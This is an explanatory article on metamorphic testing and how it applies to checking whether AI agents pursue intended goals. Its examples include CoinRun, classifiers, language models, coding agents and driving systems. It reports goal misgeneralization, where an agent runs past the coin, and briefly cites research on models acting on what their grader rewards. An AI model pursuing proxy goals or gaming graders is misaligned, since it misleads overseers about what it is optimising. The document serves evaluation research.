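# Metamorphic testing of goal-directedness in AI agents

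## What metamorphic testing is and why it suits questions about goals

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody can say what the right output is. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's would be. Software engineers have used the method since the late 1990s on compilers, search engines and scientific code. It also suits the question of whether an artificial agent, a system that takes a series of actions in some environment, is pursuing a particular goal or only behaving as if it were.

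### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of the difficulty comes from a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward available, and ended the level. Training covered 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, so the network could not rely on a memorised series of moves. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right-hand end, next to a wall.

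After training, the agent played these levels competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally went past it to the right-hand end. It could still get through levels, but it had apparently learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

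In the vocabulary of software testing, a level with the coin at the right-hand end is a source test, moving the coin is an edit, and the level with the moved coin is a follow-up test. Nobody needs to know the ideal sequence of jumps for either level. It is enough to know how the two runs should be related if the agent is after the coin: when the coin moves, the end of the agent's route should move with it. The agent broke that relation. (Langosco and colleagues did not use these terms, and they reported rates over whole sets of levels, not pair by pair, but the reasoning is the same.)

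Another possible explanation was that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of every training level, not simply going right. To test this, the team made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, and those estimates hardly changed whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

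The misgeneralization came from the training levels, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them reduced it sharply. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains more generally that a policy that pursues a stand-in for the true goal scores almost as well as one that pursues the true goal if the two rarely call for different behavior in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the case as an illustration.

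### Testing without an answer key

Most software tests need an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be a formal specification or an earlier version of the program, but very often it is a person looking at the output. The oracle problem arises when a test has no oracle, or none that is practical to use.

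A program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large road network is hard to check by brute force, because the tester must compare its answer with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions. But if all the roads are two-way, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. If the program returns 40 km in one direction and 37 km in the other, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the true distance.

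The statement about the two distances is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such relations as an implication. Let f be the function that the program should compute, and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. Then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2,

where P is a relation among the inputs and Q a relation among the outputs. Whenever P holds, Q has to hold as well. The tester substitutes the actual program for f, and the program fails the test if P is true and Q is false. For the road network, P is "the second query swaps the endpoints of the first" and Q is "the two distances are equal".

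The textbook example is the sine function, which satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is a correct output for sin(12). Few people would know, but they can run the program on both 12 and π − 12 ≈ −8.8584 and compare the outputs. A correct program gives about −0.5366 both times, apart from small rounding differences in the last digits. If the programmer had called cosine by mistake, the outputs would be 0.8439 and −0.8439. Each is a plausible value for a sine, since both lie between −1 and 1, but their signs differ, so the program is faulty.

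Passing is another matter. The table adds a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, and two more faulty programs.

| What the program computes | Output at 12 | Output at π − 12 | Output at −12 | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x (correct) | −0.5366 | −0.5366 | 0.5366 | holds | holds |
| cos x | 0.8439 | −0.8439 | 0.8439 | violated | violated |
| (sin x)² | 0.2879 | 0.2879 | 0.2879 | holds | violated |
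| 0 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds | holds |

The squared sine satisfies the first relation but violates the second, and the program that always returns 0 satisfies both. Metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient conditions for correctness, so a violation proves a fault, while a pass only rules out some possible faults. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, stress that even a complete set of relations might not be equivalent to an oracle. In practice, a few relations can still detect many faults if they differ from one another. The review cites an experiment on six programs in which, on average, three to six diverse relations per program exposed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect.

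The definition is looser than the sine example may suggest. Q need not be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues illustrate this with a search for "metamorphic", which returned about 4.2 million results, and one for "metamorphic testing", which returned 8,380. The tester also doesn't have to fix the follow-up input in advance. If the route program returns a path from a to b that passes through c, the tester can then ask for the distances from a to c and from c to b, which must add up to the original distance. This helps with agents, because a tester can watch which way an agent goes and design the edit around it. The only firm requirement is that the relation involve more than one input. It is worth checking that a sine lies between −1 and 1, but this is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns a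 single output.

The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Chen and colleagues objected that testers studied the inputs that exposed errors but made little use of those that gave the right answer, even though a faulty program can give right answers. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. A coding error makes the program skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, searching for 25 correctly returns position 6, but searching for its neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the error. Similarly, the CoinRun agent did well on every source test, and its defect showed only when someone varied the tests.

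Segura and colleagues note that programmers had checked numerical code against mathematical identities before 1998. The newer idea was to test software with any relation that should hold between runs, and it has worked on software far larger than a list search. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes work that found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers, using a very simple relation. If the statements that a program never executes on a given input are deleted, the compiled program should still behave the same on that input.

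Testers usually judge a set of relations by mutation testing. An engineer makes many copies of a working program, each with one small deliberate defect, such as an "and" changed to an "or". The share of these mutants that the tests detect is the mutation score. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Google has used the technique for years in code review, where the system shows developers planted defects that their tests have missed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could detect them, and they should not count against the tests. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that these make up between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent,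 so they cannot all be removed automatically. Mutation testing can also score tests of agents, with agents that have a known wrong goal as the mutants.

### Why a success rate cannot reveal a goal

Discussing an agent's goal precisely requires a formal model, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, which in CoinRun means the layout of the level and the positions of the player, the monsters and the coin. The agent takes an action, such as jumping to the right. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to pick its next action. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced the CoinRun agent,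 adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

In symbols, S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (Langosco and colleagues used 0.999). The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

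J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

Strictly, the CoinRun agent receives an image of the screen and not the full state, but this changes nothing in the argument.

The reward function R gives 10 for touching the coin, and R′ gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels these two events always coincide, so R and R′ are equal at every step that can occur there, and J_R(π) = J_R′(π) for every policy π. Scores from any number of those levels therefore cannot show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. To tell the two apart, the tester has to put the agent in a situation where R and R′ differ, for example by moving the coin.

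Even then the success rate is a poor guide to the agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own version of the agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent that usually goes for the coin and sometimes fails could get the same score, but a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, because coins often lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.63 points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. That seems plausible, and the recorded behaviour supports it. In one level the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A second agent, trained with their own method for telling the two goals apart, scored 71.70%, less than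 13 points higher, yet in that same level it turns round and fetches the coin.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so it may have been slightly drawn to the coin after all. Success rates can also understate an agent's pursuit of the coin, since an agent that seeks the coin but jumps badly will score low. A success rate combines the effects of the agent's goal, its ability, and how often it would reach the coin without seeking it.

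A perfect score also doesn't show how an agent will behave when the task changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on a language model in mazes where it needed a key to open a door. The agent solved every maze, but when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs.

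For a sine function, the missing oracle is mostly a matter of effort, because a good enough reference program can compute the true value. An agent's goal is harder to check. The reward function records what the designers rewarded, and CoinRun shows how far that can be from what the agent learned. Better feedback does not close the gap by itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to give either the correct label or the label a human would have given, since both are optimal in training. Asking the system is not reliable either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, meaning whatever scores their output. They noted that a model's stated reasoning often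 does not match its final action, and wrote, "On a real model we have no ground truth". To validate their measurement, they used models whose dispositions they had set themselves, which is similar to planting defects in a program. Formal measures of goal-directedness exist, but they too work by comparing behaviour with what a candidate goal would predict.

Without an answer key, a tester can derive relations from a goal hypothesis, the claim that the agent's behaviour is directed at a named outcome. If the agent is after the coin, moving the coin should redirect the agent (a change relation), and repainting the background should make no difference (an invariance relation). Researchers have begun to test language models in this way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing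 with language models, some of them on autonomous agents.

The analogy with the sine is imperfect. The identity sin(π − x) = sin x follows from the definition of the sine alone, but the expectation that the agent's route should follow the coin depends on both the goal hypothesis and some assumptions about the agent, chiefly that it can recognise the coin in its new place and reach it. An agent that runs past the coin may have a different goal, or it may never have learned to recognise a coin that is not beside a wall.

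## How the method has worked on classifiers and language models

Doubt about what a broken relation shows arose as soon as researchers tried metamorphic testing on machine learning, before they tested agents. The programs they tested took one input, gave one answer and stopped.

### Classifiers, and relations that only seem necessary

A classifier learns from a table of examples, each a row of numbers (the attributes) with a class label, and predicts the label of a new row. Christian Murphy and colleagues proposed general relations for such programs in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) lists the changes a tester can make under these relations: shuffling the data, reversing its order, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, removing some data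 or adding more.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, wrote more specific relations for two common algorithms. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier measures the distance from the new row t to every training row s,

dist(s, t) = √( Σⱼ (sⱼ − tⱼ)² ),

and gives t the commonest label among the k closest rows. A naive Bayes classifier computes P(l) · Πⱼ P(aⱼ | l) for each label l, where the aⱼ are the attributes of the new row, and picks the label with the largest product.

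If the tester swaps two columns of the table in both the training data and the new row, the prediction should stay the same. Both algorithms guarantee this, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum or a product. If the tester renames the classes, calling every A a B and every B an A, the predicted label should switch too. The algorithms also guarantee this, except when two labels tie. A program that breaks ties by taking the first label on its list can violate the relation without containing a coding error.

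Adding an uninformative attribute, one equally associated with every class, leaves naive Bayes predictions unchanged but can change those of nearest neighbours. In naive Bayes, the attribute multiplies every label's product by the same factor, so the same label still has the highest product. In nearest neighbours, a new column that holds 0 or 1,000 at random, whatever the class, dominates the distance formula and can change which neighbours are selected.

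Another plausible relation is that removing a class the classifier did not predict should leave its prediction unchanged. This holds for naive Bayes, because the remaining labels keep their order, but not for nearest neighbours. With k = 7, a correct nearest-neighbours program that finds three As, two Bs and two Cs predicts A. If the tester deletes class B from the training data and the next two nearest rows are both Cs, the program predicts C by four votes to three.

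Xie and colleagues therefore sorted their relations before running them, separating properties the algorithm must have from those users merely expect. Violating a necessary property shows a defect, while violating an expected one may show a defect or may follow from the algorithm's design. They used expected properties for what they call validation, checking whether the algorithm suits its users' needs. For example, a biologist who assumes that irrelevant columns are harmless learns something from a violation even if the code is correct. Testers of agents need to separate relations that the goal hypothesis requires from those people merely expect. This is harder than with an algorithm because no formula determines what the hypothesis requires.

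The relations found real defects in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit that bioinformatics programs build on, and detected a very high share of the defects that Xie and colleagues planted. Cross-validation, the usual check, was not enough by itself. It hides part of the data from the program and counts how many of the hidden labels the program gets right. A faulty program can still score about as well as expected, and an agent's success rate has much the same weakness.

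### Invariance and direction in language

Writing good metamorphic relations is fairly easy when the specification is clear. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) found that university students with no commercial experience could write them for five small Java programs after very little training. Ordinary language has no specification, so the tester has to rely on their sense of what a sentence means.

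The best-known attempt is CheckList, published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020. It tests language software such as sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckList's three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks simple sentences with known answers ("I didn't love the flight"), so it isn't metamorphic. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a negative phrase to a negative review should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. These tests exposed weaknesses in commercial products, notably in handling negation.

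The two metamorphic types correspond to the invariance and change relations of the previous section, except that the directional test doesn't require a change. It only requires the output to be "not more positive", so the output can stay the same. A classifier that returned the same score for every text would pass both tests, just as the program that always returns 0 passed both sine relations. To catch it, the tester has to require the output to change. Some later studies do this, including one reviewed by Zheng and colleagues that alters what a piece of code does and then checks whether a language model updates its summary of the code.

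Newer models still fail invariance tests. Zheng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their yes-or-no answers after small edits such as typos and synonyms, in some settings more than 30% of the time. In another study, slight changes to demographic details caused systems that look up documents before answering to violate up to a third of the metamorphic relations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, so the rates are less informative than the fact that such failures occurred despite high accuracy.

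A model can also pass a metamorphic test by being wrong in the same way every time. Many detectors of hallucination (the invention of false facts) rephrase a question and look for contradictions among the answers. Zheng and colleagues point out that these detectors miss a falsehood that the model repeats under every wording.

### When the rewrite changes the meaning

All of this assumes that the rewrite did what the tester intended. Racharak and colleagues, who tested the same two models with nine kinds of edit, accidentally give an example where it didn't. Under their negation relation, the answer should flip when the tester adds a negation. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the relation as written would mark a model as faulty for correctly answering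 no to both questions.

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often such tests raise false alarms. They ran 8,000 test cases, generated by four tools that change words in a text (including CheckList), on classifiers that judge sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. The tools reported 3,262 errors. The researchers drew 500 of these at random, 100 from each of five datasets, and showed each to three native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. In 44% of the sampled cases, the majority gave the rewritten text a different label from the one the tool had assumed, so the reported error was a false alarm.

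The causes were often crude word substitutions. One tool changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" but kept "negative" as the expected label. Another replaced "charged" with its legal synonym "indicted" in a question about whether to leave a phone plugged in once it was "100% charged". The raters judged that 71% of the cases failed to keep the original meaning and 57% were unnatural English, while only 15% both kept the meaning and read naturally.

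False alarms on this scale change a test's result. The raw failure rate was 41%, but if 44% of all the reported errors were false alarms, about 1,830 were genuine and the failure rate falls to 23%. Huang and colleagues give 1,435 genuine errors, but that is 44% of the total, so it looks like the count of false alarms. The correction is rough because the sample included equal numbers of errors from each dataset, regardless of how many each had produced.

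The raters also saw only cases that the tests had already flagged, so the 44% is not the share of all rewrites that go wrong. Some of the tools search for the word changes most likely to change the classifier's output, and such a search will tend to find changes that really do alter the correct answer. No one checked the cases that passed. If a rewrite reverses the meaning and the classifier gives the same answer as before, the test records a pass even though the classifier is wrong.

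Huang and colleagues built an automatic filter called AEON, which compares the few words around each change and estimates how natural the new sentence is. False alarms fell but still made up 26% of the cases it let through. Simple similarity measures do poorly here because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts. In BERT, a 2018 language model that converts words into lists of numbers, "accept" and "reject" had a similarity of 0.846 on a scale where 1 means identical.

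Whether a rewrite is harmless also depends on the task. Changing "at home" to "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" doesn't affect the sentiment, but it changes the answer if the question is where the speaker was. No edit is neutral in itself for an agent either. Moving a chair is irrelevant to an agent seeking the coin unless the chair is in the way.

Rewriting tools have improved since 2022, and in narrow domains the follow-up tests can be very reliable. Zheng and colleagues cite a system that used reasoning models to generate tests for data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata, with over 99% of the follow-up tests correct. Open-ended language is still harder, and so is choosing which relation to test. When researchers asked ChatGPT to propose relations for nine programs, many of its suggestions were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. Even in code, where meaning is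 exact, a study of defect-detection tools found that many publicly shared "meaning-preserving" transformations change what the code does.

### Language models on reworded problems

Most of this research still concerns single answers. Zheng and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of April 2026 and included 93 studies. Of these, 70 test language models or systems built on them, and 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing (some do both). They call the work on dialogue systems and agents "fragmented and insufficient". Much of it tests only one round of conversation or superficial changes of wording, and there is no common way to describe the state of the agent's surroundings or to compare whole sequences of actions. One exception is a benchmark that counts two runs as equivalent if they leave the world in the same final state, whatever the agent wrote along the way.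 Another tests simulated household robots for wasted effort. If a changed scenario leads the planner to a more efficient route that was also available in the original scenario, its original plan was not the best one.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, early 2026) is also, in practice, a test of single answers, despite its title. The experiment gave seven openly available models 19 problems from physics, economics, biology and other subjects, with no tools and nothing to act on. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, expanded, shortened, with its facts reordered, in an academic context, in a business context, and with an added contrast to another scenario.

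The researchers scored each solution by converting it and a reference solution into lists of numbers and computing how similar the lists were. They called a case stable if changing the wording moved the score by less than 0.05.

| Model | Mean similarity to reference | Mean size of change | Stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
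| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size did not predict steadiness, and the steadiest model, Qwen3-30B, is among the smallest. De Zarzà and colleagues describe an inverse relationship within families, with larger models more fragile, but in their own figures only the Qwen3 pair fits that claim. The larger gpt-oss model was steadier than the smaller one on both measures, and which of the two Hermes models was steadier depends on the measure.

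Hermes-4-70B came closest to the reference solutions but was not the steadiest model. It was stable in only half the cases. Similarity to a reference solution is also only a rough measure of correctness, because a solution with the right method and the wrong final number would probably score nearly as well as a perfect one.

Adding a contrast lowered scores the most, reducing every model's average by between 0.088 and 0.449. It is also the least convincing of the edits. De Zarzà and colleagues say that it does not strictly preserve meaning and include it as a stress test. A model that sensibly discusses the contrast will produce a text less like the reference, so its score will fall even if its answer is right. The researchers checked the machine-written versions by hand but ran each only once per model, with settings that make answers vary, so some of the score changes in the table are due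 to chance.

### Coding agents on rewritten code

Coding agents give a better idea of what a tester of goals will face, because they read and edit files, run programs and react to the results, often over dozens of steps. Code also suits the method, since a tester can change every name in a program without changing what the program does.

In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Drăgoi (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Each task came in its original form and in three rewritten forms. The first renamed classes, methods and variables, about 900 per task. The second also restructured control flow, for example by replacing "for" loops with "while" loops, and the third made both changes and also reordered the methods. Each agent attempted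 every version ten times, and the projects' own test suites scored the results.

Much of the work went into making sure the rewrites were harmless. Renaming a class breaks a project if a database or outside framework refers to the class by its old name, so the renaming tool skipped such cases. It applied each new name throughout the project, including the tests, and a language model updated the task description to match. Without these precautions, errors caused by the rewrites would have looked like failures by the agent.

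No rewrite produced a significant change in average success. Claude Code scored 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher on the rewritten projects, and Codex stayed within 1.3 points of its original score. Scores varied more between repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions, with a typical spread of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Because noise that large could hide a real change, Drăgoi also tested directly for equivalence, defined as averages on the original and rewritten tasks within 2.5 points of each other. Claude Code's results were equivalent on 19 of 25 tasks and Codex's on 13 of 24. The rest were inconclusive.

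Language models working without tools have done worse. Drăgoi cites a study of program repair in which all seven models fixed fewer bugs after similar rewrites, with drops ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16.0% for Llama 3.1. The drop was larger on code that the models seemed to have seen before, which suggests that part of their original success came from memory. In another study, rewriting programs lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting their output by as much as 68%. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but it is plausible, as Drăgoi argues, that agents do better because they can run the code, read the error messages and correct a mistaken first guess. Part of the gap may also be due to the agents' stronger models. The agents may also have recognised some of the code, because the renaming covered only the files near the expected solution.

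An agent's ability to recover makes its goals harder to test. It may start with a remembered fix, find that it fails and work its way to the right result, and only the record of its steps, not the final score, might show this. On the most heavily rewritten projects, Claude Code read about 16% more lines of code and Codex about 14% more, but the evidence is thin. The first figure rests on 13 tasks and is barely significant, and the second is not significant. Effort also varied widely for no visible reason. Ten Codex runs on one rewritten task got the same score but used anywhere from 1.7 million to 19.1 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. An invariance relation about the finished code would have held across all ten runs, but one about the amount of work would have failed even though the tester had changed nothing between runs.

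## How the method has worked on driving systems and robots

Few of a self-driving car's decisions have one right answer. Two good drivers on the same bend hold the wheel at slightly different angles. Early metamorphic tests of driving software edited separate pictures from a drive and compared the steering before and after each edit. Later tests compare whole journeys, and only these tests can show whether the car is steering toward a destination.

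### Steering on altered pictures

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network took pictures from a car's camera and returned a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way. The team changed the brightness and contrast of the pictures, blurred, shifted, stretched and rotated them, and added fog and rain with photo-editing filters. Because the road was still the same, the steering angle should not have changed.

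Exact equality would have flagged harmless differences, so the team allowed a margin. Let θ̂ be the human-labelled steering angle for the original picture and θₜ the network's angle on the altered one. The network passes if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is its mean squared error on the unaltered pictures and λ is a number the tester chooses. A large λ hides real errors and a small one raises false alarms. This is not quite a metamorphic relation, because θ̂ is an answer key. It also gives the least accurate network the most room. Taken at face value, the published errors and a λ of 5 let the most accurate of the three networks be 12.5 degrees off and the least accurate nearly 18.

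With λ at 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 on pictures that combined several edits, and 330 on pictures with one simple edit. The totals depend heavily on λ, with rain producing 6,133 errors at λ = 1 and only 63 at λ = 10. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of separate defects, since 4,112 of the fog errors, nearly two-thirds of all the errors reported, came from a single network.

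Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and counted 130 false positives, about 2%. This is far below the 44% that Huang and colleagues found for reworded sentences, but Tian's team was judging its own tool and had already removed doubtful edits. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees can change the correct steering, so for the simple edits the team kept only settings where the average error stayed close to the error on the original pictures. This filter can discard good tests. If a network steers badly whenever a picture is slightly darker, its average error rises and the filter removes the darker pictures that expose the defect.

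Within months, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that the weather effects were unnatural, with fog that looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph and rain that looked like lines drawn over a dry scene. Nobody can tell whether an odd steering angle on such a picture comes from the network or from the test. They trained an image generator on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain and used it to redraw sunny scenes from Udacity's data in those conditions. Their relation needs no human label, because it is violated whenever the network's steering angles on the sunny picture and the redrawn one differ by more than a fixed bound.

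| Network | Weather | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman | snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The choice of bound makes a sevenfold difference for Chauffeur in snow but hardly matters for Autumn, which was more than 40 degrees off in all its rain violations. Both had finished above Rwightman in the competition, so good results in fine weather did not predict steadiness in bad weather. But the team judged the pictures' realism by eye and reported no check for false positives, so some of the violations may be due to the image generator.

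Neither study could have shown where a car was going, because the networks only converted images into steering angles and had no destination. Even two cars bound for different towns steer alike on the same bend. Unchanged steering shows that perception and control are stable under the edit. This is useful to know before testing for goals, because an agent that can't detect the road in the rain will look aimless whatever its goal. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) noted that most work on checking neural networks still concerned single calls to the network, not the sequence of decisions that a policy makes. The only study they discuss under metamorphic testing is DeepRoad.

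### Obstacles that disappear

In early 2018 Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system, which was already controlling cars on the road. They examined the part that turns laser-scanner readings into a list of obstacles. The scanner normally returns more than 100,000 points per frame. Apollo first discards points outside the region of interest (the roads and junctions where the car can drive), then looks for cars, cyclists and pedestrians among the rest.

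Stray points outside the region should therefore not make any obstacle inside it disappear. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in a frame, and O′ is the set it finds after the tester scatters extra points outside the region, then O ⊆ O′ should hold. Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random for each of three noise levels. Apollo lost obstacles in 27 frames with 10 extra points, in 121 with 100 points, and in 335 with 1,000 points. In one frame, 10 points made a pedestrian disappear. These counts are minimums, because the researchers compared only the number of obstacles and would have missed a frame in which a real one disappeared and a false one appeared.

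This is stronger evidence than a count of steering differences. The relation follows from Baidu's own description of its filter, so it is a necessary property rather than just an expected one, and it doesn't depend on a disputable threshold. Baidu confirmed the error nine days after the researchers reported it and suggested training the software on altered data. However, the tests left out the component that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, so the full system might still track a pedestrian missed in one frame. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in Apollo's camera software. Brightening or darkening parts of a scene made its obstacle detection inconsistent.

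Edits to a whole scene are harder to control than a few stray points. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland tested a simulated drone by rotating its surroundings, which should not have affected how it flew. The drone had trouble landing in some orientations because the researchers had rotated every object except the sun, and a shadow sometimes fell across the landing pad. The failure was real and led them to fit a better vision sensor, but it had nothing to do with rotation. Someone testing an agent's goal could easily make the same mistake by moving the target and unknowingly changing how visible it is.

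### Rules of the road

Other relations come from what people expect of a careful driver. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes eleven of them from earlier research. Under five, the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, night falls, the weather turns from sunny to rainy, or the tester adds a vehicle or a pedestrian ahead. The other six apply while the car is avoiding an obstacle. Its steering should not change if the tester alters the car's speed, size or position, alters the obstacle's size or speed, or adds other road users.

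In DeepRoad, adding rain should not change the car's steering, whereas here it should reduce the car's speed. The two relations are compatible because they cover different behaviours. Whether an edit calls for an invariance relation or a change relation therefore also depends on which part of the behaviour the tester measures.

"Slow down in the rain" gives a direction but no amount, so any threshold is open to dispute. A drop from 50 to 49 km/h satisfies the wording. If the tester accepts any drop, a car that ignores the rain will pass about half the time, because its speed varies a little from run to run. Requiring a 10% drop will flag a car that was already moving slowly in traffic or waiting at a red light. The test also has to check for the slowdown at the right time. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), which describes a forerunner of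 the eleven-relation study, points out that a car has no reason to brake for a pedestrian who is still far away. Its method defines a "critical interval" for each relation and checks for the slowdown only within that interval.

Several of the steering relations are doubtful. Changing the car's position can mean starting it in a different lane, where it no longer has the obstacle in front of it and doesn't need to swerve. A larger obstacle may call for a wider berth. These relations are expected properties at best, and a car that violates one may be driving well.

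The method for comparing journeys is more useful than some of the relations. Each simulated drive produces a record of the car's speed and position at regular intervals. If a pedestrian stands ten metres further on in the follow-up test, the car stops a little later, and a moment-by-moment comparison would show large differences in speed between two equally good drives. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* handles this with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one record, within limits and without changing the order of events, until it fits the other as closely as possible. For a relation under which speed should stay the same, Yousefizadeh and colleagues then measure the violation as

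E = (1/|M|) Σ ( |vₛ − v_f| − φ ),

where M is the set of matched moments, vₛ and v_f are the speeds in the source and follow-up tests, and φ is the difference the tester is willing to overlook. A positive E is a violation, and its size shows how serious.

The 2025 study had a narrower purpose than finding violations. Its authors wanted to know what changes when engineers update a driving system, so they ran every test on two versions of InterFuser, which steers by camera and laser scanner. One version was the original and the other had undergone further training on new data. Both drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The search looked for scenarios and edits that maximised

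|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

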